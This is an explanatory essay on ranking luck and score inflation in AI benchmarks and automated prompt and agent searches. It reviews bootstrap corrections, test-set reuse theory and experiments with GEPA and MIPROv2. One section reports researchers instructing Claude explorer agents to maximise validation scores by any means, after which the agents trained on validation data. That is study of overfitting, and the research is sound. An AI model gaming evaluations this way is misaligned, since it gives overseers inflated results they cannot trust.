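For a leaderboard that publishes every entry's result on every task, we can estimate ranking luck without collecting new data. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do this with a bootstrap, a method that imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. For a benchmark with N tasks, it works as follows:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the N, where m is smaller than N and the same task can come up more than once. Keep every entry's result on each task drawn.
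2. Rank the entries by their scores on these m tasks.
3. For each rank, take the entry that landed there and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the m tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences for each rank and multiply them by √(m/N).

In each repetition, we treat an entry's score on the full benchmark as its true score, so we can see how far the top score on a small sample overstates that entry's true score. The last step scales this overstatement down, because a score on m tasks is noisier than one on N. Drawing whole tasks preserves the tendency of entries to succeed and fail on the same ones.

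Xu and colleagues resample m tasks each time, fewer than the benchmark's full N, because an ordinary bootstrap, which draws N, can underestimate the inflation. When two entries are equally good, the gap between their scores on the full benchmark is pure luck, but the ordinary bootstrap treats it as a real difference and so makes the leader's position look more secure than it is. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise that hides small gaps but not large ones. Xu and colleagues set m to N raised to the power 0.9, which gives 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500.

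The estimate applies to a rank, not to a particular entry. Second- and third-place scores usually need correcting too, because those entries were also luckier than average. Among equally good entries, those near the bottom tend to have scores that are too low.

### An audit of 14 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks covering software engineering, customer service, instruction following and other tasks. The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. The table shows some of these results.

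| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
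| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The largest corrections were on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Tau2 Telecom, with 114 tasks, needed almost none because its leader was well ahead of the rest.

The last column comes from the same repetitions. For each entry, Xu and colleagues find the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of its results. They then go down the leaderboard, adding entries to the top tier as long as all the ranges in the tier share at least one rank. The benchmark can't determine the order of entries within a tier, but they may still differ in quality.

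SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from 12 code repositories, and each leaderboard entry combines a language model with an agent program. In a snapshot from February 2026, two entries tied for first place at 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the repetitions, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. Of the 173 entries, 13 shared the top tier using ranges that cover 80% of the results, and 29 did using ranges that cover 99%.

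The correction of 0.9 points is smaller than a simple calculation would suggest. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the 13 entries in the top tier were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would be about 3 points too high. But the entries share much of their error because they attempted the same tasks, and real differences in quality within the tier would lower the inflation further.

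The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of these increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues take this as a reason for caution about claims of a new record. Those seven improvements could still be real, because the previous leader's score was probably inflated too, and each gain may therefore be overstated by much less than 0.9 points.

### How well does the correction work?

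To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranked the entries on one half, and rescored the leader on the other. The leader's score fell by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks. This drop is larger than the corrections in the audit because the leader's score is inflated about 1.4 times as much on half a benchmark as on a full one. After the bootstrap correction, the average size of the remaining error was 0.73 points.

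The results varied a good deal between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench instruction following, it fell only from 7.83 to 3.22. On Tau2 Telecom, the correction overshot and turned an error of +0.22 into −0.41. The correction is known to overshoot when the leader is truly well ahead, because the small samples make its position look less secure than it is.

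The researchers also simulated 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew every entry's true quality. On average, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 points too high after it, compared with 0.46 after an ordinary bootstrap. The typical error in a single benchmark (the root mean square) fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55. The method estimates the average luck of first-placed entries and can't measure how lucky a particular winner was.

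The choice of m affects the correction more than the headline figures suggest. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the estimated correction ranges from 1.12 points with 268 tasks per repetition to 1.91 with 12. The 0.9 figure is lower because the leaders are tied and share the average of the corrections for first and second place. On all 14 benchmarks, the researchers' default gave the smallest correction of the six values they tried. Their simulations support values near the default for most leaderboards, but smaller values do better when many entries are exactly tied.

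Their proof that the correction removes most of the bias on large benchmarks rests on three assumptions:

- The tasks are independent random draws from one population.
- The set of entries is fixed.
- The entries fall into groups of exactly equal quality, with clear gaps between groups.

The third is a deliberate simplification. Xu and colleagues tested the first on SWE-bench Verified by letting results for all tasks from the same repository shift together. The estimated inflation barely changed, from 1.12 points to 1.16, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. The amount of inflation therefore seems more certain than the size of the top tier.

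The same theory gives a rough guide to benchmark size. Inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, reducing the expected inflation to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks.

For agent search, the bootstrap's most serious limitation is that it assumes a fixed set of entries. Suppose a developer tries 30 versions of an agent on the 500 tasks and submits only the best. The other 29 are not on the leaderboard, so the bootstrap can't account for the luck in choosing among them. It also can't detect luck that the developer built into the agent by learning from earlier scores on the same tasks. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting and adaptive submissions as separate sources of bias. Someone running their own search can solve the first problem by keeping every candidate's results, but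 the second would remain because resampling the old tasks can't show how an agent tailored to them would do on new ones.

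## Why has reuse done less damage than the worst case allows?

The worst-case inflation after k adaptive submissions to n questions grows as √(k/n), but the image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions showed far less. Large test sets account for much of the difference. Researchers have proposed four other explanations: candidates make the same mistakes, questions have many possible answers, people forget or discount earlier results, and successful methods have short descriptions. More than one may be true, but not all of them would help a search with about 100 selection questions.

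### Candidates that make the same mistakes

The union bound adds up every candidate's chance of a misleading score, as if no two candidates could be lucky on the same questions. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) show in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that this sum overestimates the risk when candidates resemble each other. They define similarity as the probability that two candidates are both right or both wrong on a random question. If similarity is high, a lucky draw of questions raises both scores together, so the second candidate adds little to the chance of an extreme score.

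The proof groups the candidates around a smaller number of representatives. A candidate's score can be very inaccurate only if its representative's score is also inaccurate, or if the two scores differ by much more than they should. Such a large difference is very unlikely when the candidate and its representative disagree on few questions, so the bound depends mainly on the number of representatives.

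Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found an average similarity of 85%, whereas models with the same accuracies and independent mistakes would have 62%. With 50,000 test images, the ordinary union bound guarantees scores within 1 point of true accuracy for about 257,000 fixed models. Taking similarity into account raises this number about fourfold. For a given number of models, however, it shrinks the margin of error by only about 4%, because the margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm.

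Similarity does more to reduce average inflation. For two models with 75.6% accuracy (the average of the 66), a similarity of 85% means their errors correlate at about 0.59. Only the unshared 41% of the error variance can change their ranking. If all the models were equally good, the best score would be inflated by about a third less than with independent errors.

Similarity among candidates can also help in an adaptive search, but the theorem then requires that all the candidates the search could have proposed, whatever scores it received, fall into relatively few groups. Mania and colleagues measured similarity only among candidates that searches actually proposed. In one automated search for network designs, similarity was 97.5%, compared with about 94% expected if models of that accuracy made mistakes independently.

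Language models share mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve. Under complementary labels, agents that give the same wrong answers also share label noise.

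Candidates in one agent search often call the same language model, so they are probably very similar. In the experiments by Hu and Tang, rewriting an instruction changed whether the answer was right on only about 3% to 20% of questions. With 16 selection questions, the final scores were still inflated by 13 to 20 points. Similarity reduces the inflation by some fraction, but a lot remains when the selection set is that small.

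### More answer options

The boosting attack collects slight hints about each answer. Ruling out one answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the correct one, but a random guess on a question with 1,000 options is almost always wrong, and ruling it out still leaves 999 possible answers.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that with m equally plausible options, k submissions scored on n test examples can inflate a score by at most about √(k/(mn)), ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as k is below about n/m. So an attacker needs at least about m times as many submissions to reach a given inflation. Inflation from the best practical attack in the paper is smaller still, growing as √(k/n)/m. A follow-up paper, *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019), settled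 how much overfitting is possible.

A real attacker rarely starts from random guesses. Feldman and colleagues used an existing ImageNet model to narrow the options, for example to the two classes it rated most likely for each image. Their best attack inflated accuracy by about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. The boosting attack would add about 10 points with the same number of submissions and 50,000 yes-or-no questions.

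Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest reading m as the number of plausible answers to a hard question, and n as the number of hard questions. GPQA has only four options per question, and a good language model can often reject one or two, so the protection is slight. The number of hard questions is also smaller than the full 88. More options would not reduce luck in the ranking either, because an agent with 45% accuracy has the same standard error whether each question has four options or 1,000.

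### Analysts who forget

An attacker makes full use of every score, but a person might remember only the last few experiments, or settle on an approach early and pay little attention to later results. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) models both habits. It represents everything the analyst currently knows as a state. Each new result updates the state, and the state determines the next question.

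- A progressive analyst forgets. If two analysts start in different states and then receive the same result, the distance between their states shrinks by at least a factor λ, which is below 1.
- A conservative analyst discounts new results. Each result can move the state less than the one before it, by a factor η below 1.

If λ or η stays fixed, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, as it does for candidates chosen in advance. The proof replaces the analyst with one who uses only a limited number of results and shows that the two behave almost identically. For a progressive analyst, the number of results that matter is of order

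log(1/(1 − λ))/log(1/λ).

This is about 22 for an analyst who forgets 10% at each step and about 460 for one who forgets 1%. A 30-round search would therefore benefit only if it forgot quickly. The guarantees also assume that a suitable algorithm answers the questions, possibly by adding noise, but agent searches normally use plain scores.

I think this is the least convincing of the four explanations when applied to agent search. The meta agent in Meta Agent Search uses its whole archive for each proposal, and even a hill climber that discards every score keeps the lucky answers in its current best program. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, object more broadly that a theory about researchers' short memories seems untestable, and that it gives no way to spot overfitting when it happens.

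### Short descriptions

Arora and Zhang argue that reuse has done less damage than the worst case allows because successful methods are simple to describe. There are at most 2ᵏ methods with a k-bit description (k now counts bits, not submissions). If the meaning of each description is fixed before anyone draws the test set, the union bound covers all of them at once, and the error is of order √(k/n). This bound holds no matter how many experiments the researchers ran or how they used the results.

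Researchers who know how a neural network was trained can train their own from a different random start, so a description of the network doesn't need to list its parameters. There can be millions of them, and listing them would make the description too long for the bound to be useful.

The length of the description depends on what its reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert referee who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. The referee understands everything known before falling asleep, so for ImageNet, "train with momentum 0.9" needs no explanation. Batch normalisation came later and has to be explained in full, because it may have become popular for doing well on such test sets.

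Arora and Zhang describe ResNet-152, an ImageNet model, in 426 bits, counting English text at one bit per character. The model's measured error on 50,000 images was 4.49%, and their upper bound on its true error is 7.39%. The 426-bit figure assumes that the referee reading the description already knows the training procedure of AlexNet, an earlier model that may have been developed without the test set. Otherwise the description takes 729 bits and the bound rises to 8.49%.

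### Rebuilding a result from 32 tokens

A human researcher can't really forget what happened after 2012, but a fresh AI agent knows nothing about an earlier agent's experiments except what its prompt contains. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) use this difference to test the explanation directly in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Their agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus, design machine learning models rather than other agents.

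1. An "explorer" edits a training script, trains a model and receives its score on a validation set. It does this up to several hundred times. Each new best score is a checkpoint.
2. For every checkpoint, a "compressor" reads the explorer's logs and code and describes the method in at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. A "reproducer" receives this description and the training data. It has no access to the explorer's code, its logs or the validation set.
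4. The researchers compare the validation scores of the reproducer's model and the explorer's.

The eight tasks included predicting income from census data, classifying images, modelling language and training a reward model. Seven of the validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, and the one for language modelling had 5 million tokens. The explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on held-out data throughout.

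With either 32 or 64 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the description left out too much detail. In a separate language-modelling run, Bertran and colleagues shortened the description further. Performance held up at 16 tokens but collapsed at 8, because the batch size and other important settings no longer fit.

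They also gave reproducers an empty description on six of the tasks. These reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt and never came close to its later results, so the real descriptions carried useful information.

The 5% criterion is relative and fairly loose. For a model with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the reproducer could score 4.7 points lower and still pass, so the test can miss overfitting of a few points, about as much as most of the benchmark studies found.

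Claude also knows more than Arora and Zhang's sleeping referee. One of the CIFAR-10 descriptions simply names batch normalisation, which researchers invented years after that benchmark appeared. The validation and held-out examples were random halves of the benchmark's standard test set. If the field's favourite methods have overfitted that test set, they would do too well on both halves, and the comparison would not reveal it. It tests only for overfitting by the explorer's own search. (Claude might also have memorised some validation examples during training. Bertran and colleagues argue against this but can't rule it out.)

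### One bit of feedback per attempt

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues let the explorer learn only whether the new model had beaten the best so far after each attempt. This is a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a rule for leaderboards.

The error bound comes from counting the possible sequences of replies. With the training data and random seeds fixed, the explorer's behaviour depends only on the replies it has received. Each sequence of replies therefore leads to one particular model, whatever the validation set contains. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. If the explorer has T attempts, the other j − 1 improvements up to the jth can fall in at most

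N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then limit the error at the jth improvement to

√(ln(2N_j/δ_j)/(2n)),

where δ_j is the permitted probability of failure at that improvement.

Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 attempts and stopped after seven improvements, limits that have to be fixed in advance. They divided a total failure probability of 5% equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement, where only one sequence is possible, and only 4.7 points at the seventh, where about 14 million are possible.

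On all eight tasks, explorers that received one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as explorers that received numerical scores, or slightly better. For the five classification tasks, a tighter version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

### Forcing the agents to overfit

If short descriptions explain the lack of overfitting, it should be impossible to rebuild overfitted results from a short description. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told explorers to maximise the validation score by any means and let them read every validation example and its label. They also shrank the validation sets for five tasks, in one case to 200 examples, and added wrong labels in two.

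The explorers soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score in relative terms. Reproducers given 128-token descriptions could not match the validation scores, and their performance followed the explorers' held-out results.

A reproducer that fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation score counted as a warning of overfitting. This rule flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64. That is a good result, but the overfitted checkpoints had been trained on the validation examples, a crude form of overfitting that a reproducer without those examples can't copy. The experiment provides little evidence about the milder inflation that comes from picking the luckiest of many candidates that weren't trained on those examples.

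### The same bounds on 88 questions

Agent searches often use between 16 and 120 selection questions. The table shows the one-bit bound for several sizes, with full labels and the same limits of 50 attempts and seven improvements.

| Selection questions | Bound at first improvement | Bound at seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 points | 74 points |
| 88 | 18 points | 35 points |
| 128 | 15 points | 29 points |
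| 1,000 | 5.3 points | 10.5 points |
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |

The 18-point bound at the first improvement doesn't reflect any selection, because the first improvement is the first candidate. The sharper bound for classification hardly helps here, since its advantage nearly disappears when accuracy is close to 50%. With one complementary label per question, as in the method of Yin and colleagues, the bounds for 88 four-option questions are three times as wide. They are 54 points at the first improvement and 106 at the seventh, which is too wide to guarantee anything.

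A short description limits the error less tightly when there are fewer questions. To guarantee an error below 20 points with 95% confidence, a description can have about 570 bits if there are 5,000 questions, but only about 5 bits if there are 88, which is enough to pick one of 28 candidates. The 426 bits for ResNet-152 would be far too many for 88 questions. For a 32-token description with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the general bound is about 20 points on 5,000 questions and more than 100 points on 88. Bertran and colleagues note that this bound is loose because it treats all strings of tokens as equally likely.

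Passing the reproduction test is weak evidence that a score from a small set is accurate. Suppose a search generates 30 candidate agents before scoring any of them. The winner's number on the list takes only five bits, and anyone with the list can use it to rebuild the agent exactly. If the agent's replies don't vary between runs, the rebuilt copy will get the same inflated score on the same 88 questions. The test can expose an agent that memorised answers, but not one that scored well because the questions happened to suit it.

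One-bit feedback may also be less useful when a search scores agents on few questions. Bertran and colleagues suggest that it worked because the explorer was often choosing between methods that differed greatly in performance. Suppose a new agent is truly 5 points better than the current best, and the difference between their scores is as noisy as it was for the two agents compared earlier. On 5,000 fully labelled questions, the new agent would almost always score higher. On 88 questions, it would do so about 85% of the time with full labels and 67% with complementary labels. Both rates would be lower if the current best already had an inflated score.

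The one-bit guarantee also requires that the search receive no other information about the selection set. AFlow's logs and Meta-Harness's execution traces contain such information, so the bound still would not apply if either system hid the numerical scores.

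## How much do automated agent and prompt searches overstate their gains?

Hu and Tang provide the most direct measurements of inflation on small selection sets. They let language models rewrite their own instructions and checked the results on 600 held-out items. Average inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256.

The 16-item results are also a rough guide to searches on weak labels. For an agent with 45% accuracy, a score from 88 four-option questions, each with one complementary label, is about as noisy as a score from 16 fully labelled questions.

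### A loop that rewrites its own instruction

In these experiments, a candidate is a short instruction telling a language model how to do a task. There were three tasks: TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (grade-school maths problems). The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each run started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question.", and went through 20 rounds of the following steps:

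1. The model reads the current instruction (the incumbent), a description of the task and four items that the incumbent got wrong. It then writes four new versions.
2. The software scores the new versions on the selection set, which stays the same for the whole run.
3. The best new version replaces the incumbent if it has a higher score. Otherwise, the incumbent stays.

This rule for replacing the incumbent is called greedy acceptance. A full run tests about 80 candidates.

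Hu and Tang first ran an exploratory study with three runs per configuration. Its flaw was that the failures shown to the model came from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the model a wider range of examples to learn from. They then pre-registered five hypotheses and ran a second study with eight runs per configuration and 600 new held-out items. This time the failures came from a separate pool of 256 items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

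### Most rewrites make the instruction worse

In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the 600 held-out items without letting those scores influence the search. On TREC, 75% to 100% of first-round rewrites improved the one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the instructions made little difference. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote them for the smallest one, 9% to 20% of its later rewrites helped.

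When a search accepts a harmful proposal, the measured difference overstates the proposal's true effect. Suppose a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points. Greedy acceptance keeps this rewrite only if chance adds more than 5 points, which happens 16% of the time. When it does, chance adds 7.6 points on average, so a real loss of 5 points looks like a gain of 2.6.

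In the pre-registered runs with 16 selection items, greedy acceptance replaced the incumbent 69 times, and 19 of these changes lowered held-out accuracy. With 256 items, 49 of 150 changes lowered it. Many of these losses were too small to separate from noise in the held-out scores. Changes that lowered accuracy by at least 1.8 points made up 19% of all changes with 16 items and 11% with 256.

### Does the size formula work on real rewrites?

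In the normal model, the fraction of the winner's measured lead that is real equals the reliability. To test this, Hu and Tang split the 600 held-out items 200 times into a mock selection set and a remainder. Each time, they picked each round's best rewrite using the selection set, then measured its lead on the remainder.

The predicted fraction differed from the observed one by 0.064 on average across nine combinations of model, task and software, with selection sets of 8 to 256 items. Using the actual distribution of quality instead of a normal distribution reduced the error to 0.034. With 16 items, the real lead ranged from 1% to 51% of the measured lead.

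This test is fairly easy, because the predictions and the outcomes come from the same runs. In a harder test, Hu and Tang used the typical effects of rewrites in a separate pilot study to predict how much real loops would overstate the gain from the first change they accepted. They looked only at the 72 changes accepted in the first round, when no earlier decision had used the selection set.

| Selection items | Predicted overstatement | Observed overstatement |
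|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 points | 9.1 points |
| 64 | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 256 | 1.3 points | 0.1 points |

Predicted and observed overstatement agree well on average, but the predictions are far off in some settings. With 16 items, the observed overstatement on Banking77 was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, and on TREC with the smallest model it was 1.9 against a predicted 5.9. These observed figures are averages over only four and six changes, respectively.

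### Inflation at the end of a run

The table shows the final instructions of the pre-registered runs with greedy acceptance. Held-out gains are improvements over the starting sentence.

| Model and task | Inflation with 16 items | With 64 | With 256 | Held-out gain with 16 items | With 64 | With 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
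| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

Selection scores were greatly inflated both where the search worked and where it failed. On TREC, the loops found much better instructions. On Banking77, they found no better instructions, yet with 16 items the selection score still rose by 12.5 points. Someone who saw only the selection scores could not have told the two cases apart.

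With 16 items, the loops overstated their gains by an average of 7.6 points in rounds 1 to 3 and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. The overstatement grew by a factor of about 1.8 while the number of candidates tested grew from about 8 to about 62. In a fixed pool of equally good candidates, the same increase in candidates would multiply the overstatement by 1.6. If the overstatement grew with the square root of the number of candidates, as in the boosting attack, it would be multiplied by 2.8. The comparison is rough because these candidates differed in quality, but it suggests that the loops behaved much more like ordinary selection than like the worst case.

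### A lucky incumbent is hard to replace

An incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score because the loop keeps using the same selection items. Suppose its true accuracy is 60% but it scores 74%. A new version with a true accuracy of 65% and no luck scores 65%, so the loop rejects it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It is weaker if the new version answers most items the same way as the incumbent, because it benefits from much of the same luck.

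The same mechanism limits further overstatement. If the incumbent's score is already too high, a challenger needs even more luck to look better without being better. With 16 items, when the incumbent had itself won on the same items, accepted changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average. The formula gives 9.7 points for comparable decisions on fresh items.

It is less clear whether lock-in makes the search reject many real improvements. In runs where every candidate had a held-out score, the share of rewrites that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that improved held-out accuracy by more than 1.8 points fell almost as fast, from 32% to 2.3%. The loops might have missed some smaller gains, since another 14% of rewrites in rounds 11 to 20 were better by 0 to 1.8 points, but noise in the held-out scores could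 explain those. These runs also used 256 selection items, so luck inflated the incumbents' scores only a little. With 16 items, lock-in could block more real improvements.

Drawing new selection items every round would prevent the current best candidate from keeping a score it got by luck. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting with three runs, and it did not raise the final gain.

### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

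If most rewrites are harmful, it seems sensible to demand stronger evidence before accepting one. The pre-registered study compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules:

- **McNemar's test** considers only the items on which exactly one of the two instructions is right. It accepts the new version if it wins more of these than chance would easily explain. At the 5% level, this takes at least five wins and no losses, or a measured gain of 31 points on 16 items.
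- **Select-then-confirm** picks the best version on half of the selection items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- **The Bayes gate** combines the measured gains with what a pilot study found about typical rewrites. It accepts a version if its expected true gain is positive and its measured gain is too.

In Hu and Tang's tests of single decisions on 16 fresh items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. On the settings where both were available, the Bayes gate did 0.77 points better than greedy, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy.

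Over whole runs with 16 items, the advantage disappeared. The Bayes gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points below to 0.1 above. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, which could be due to chance. McNemar's test clearly hurt results on TREC, where it ended 7.4 points below greedy with the smaller model and 12.3 below with the larger one.

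One likely reason is that the single decisions used fresh items, so the incumbent's score wasn't inflated by earlier luck. In a full run, the incumbent's lucky score already makes changes harder to accept under the greedy rule, and a stricter rule makes them harder still. Strict rules also block large early improvements. In eight TREC runs with the 7B model, McNemar's test accepted only one change in total. PACE, a sequential test designed for such loops, needs at least eight more wins than losses, which is rare on 16 items. The Bayes gate also depends on its pilot. On GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run, the gate ended 5.7 points below greedy.

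### The validation scores of GEPA and MIPROv2

Prompt optimisers already in use show the same problem. Hu and Tang tested two of them, GEPA and MIPROv2, with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, answering the questions. GEPA keeps a growing pool of programs and has a larger model (here Qwen3.8-27B) reflect on failures to improve their instructions. MIPROv2 writes a set of instructions at the start (16 in these experiments), then searches among them with Bayesian optimisation. Both return the program with the best validation score.

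The table compares the gain on the selection set with the held-out gain, averaged over five runs. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 evaluations and MIPROv2 had 24 trials.

| Optimiser and task | Measured gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Measured gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
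| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

On TREC with 16-item validation sets, GEPA's validation scores implied a gain of 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2, an overstatement of 19.6 points. The returned program's validation score was 14.1 points too high, and the starting program's score on the same sets happened to be 5.5 points too low.

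The overstatement is more serious when little is left to gain. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from a program that an earlier run had optimised. With 16 selection items, the measured gain was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. When they restarted their own greedy loop from a competent instruction, the measured gains were 14.8 and 11.7 points, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2.

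These figures show the error a user makes by treating the optimiser's validation score as an estimate of performance. They don't cast doubt on the published gains for GEPA, which were measured on separate test sets.

The size formula is less accurate for GEPA than for the simple loops. Large overstatements were 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted size, and they exceeded the prediction by more after longer searches. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA's pool has already been selected using the validation set, which the formula does not account for.

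### Checking the gain on 64 unused items

A small independent check removes most of the overstatement. Hu and Tang scored only the starting instruction and the incumbent from late in the run on 64 items that the search had not used for selection. The check takes 128 evaluations, compared with about 1,280 for the search with 16 selection items.

In 151 runs with 16 selection items, the gain measured by the loop was too high by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The gain measured on the 64 unused items had no average bias and a typical error of 5.7 points. Using 64 selection items instead of 16 would have quadrupled the number of evaluations in the search and still left a typical error of 9.0 points.

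An error of 5.7 points is nearly as large as the average true gain in these runs, which was 6.2 points. The check can reveal a false gain of 25 points, but confirming a real gain of 3 points would take a few hundred items. The check also adds little when the selection set is already large. With 256 selection items, the loop's own measured gain had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 points for the 64-item check.

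All of these experiments optimised prompts for models with at most 27 billion parameters, on tasks with a definite right answer. None involved agents that use tools over many steps. Such agents vary more from run to run, and the formula predicts that this extra noise would increase inflation if the candidates' true quality varied as much as it did in these experiments. Other studies cover larger models and whole agents, but most did not measure inflation.

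### Large pools of similar prompts

*The Winner’s Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) provides the closest independent measurement, again for prompts. It examines the common practice of trying multiple prompts on a small set of items and reporting the best score. It uses two small language models on three text classification tasks, with up to 100 candidate prompts and 20 to 200 selection items. Inflation in the best score grew with the number of candidates and fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items. It reached 8.8 points with 100 candidates and 100 items on a task that involves classifying sentences as subjective or not.

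The preprint also estimates that pools of 105 to 111 candidate prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. Prompts written by a language model were the least varied, with 100 of them equivalent to about 2 to 4 independent draws. The same number of handwritten or paraphrased prompts would be equivalent to 14 to 24. A search that has a language model write many more prompts may therefore add fewer real alternatives than one would expect from the number of prompts in its log.

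The largest inflation figure, 8.8 points, is hard to reconcile with those effective counts. On 100 items, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 5 points, so 8.8 points is at least 1.76 standard errors. It would take about 16 independent, equally good candidates to produce that much inflation, while 3.5 would produce less than 5 points. The effective count probably reflects differences in quality as well as shared luck, so it shouldn't simply replace N in the size formula.

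### Rewriting the whole harness

A harness is everything around the language model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control code. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether automatically improved harnesses still help on new tasks. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

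The search used 45 tasks for learning and 10 for choosing the best harness. On the remaining 34 tasks, the chosen harness raised the success rate by 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged for GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini. The average success rate across the three models was 63.2% both before and after.

This is a failure to transfer rather than an inflated score. There was little improvement to lose, although Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to severe overfitting. The evolved harness raised the single-attempt success rate only from 67.6% to 69.7% even when the search used the same 89 tasks as the final evaluation, with test results as feedback. A success rate of 63% on 34 tasks has a standard error of about 8 points for a single run, so the final test could easily have missed a true gain of 2 points. The score used to choose a harness came from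 only 10 tasks and had a standard error of about 15 points. The search may have failed to find a better harness, or found one and not picked it.

Their other comparison counts a task as solved if any attempt passes the tests. Five rounds of harness evolution solved 79.0% of tasks by this measure, an apparent gain of over 11 points, but running the original harness five times solved 82.0%. Most of the apparent improvement came from having more attempts.

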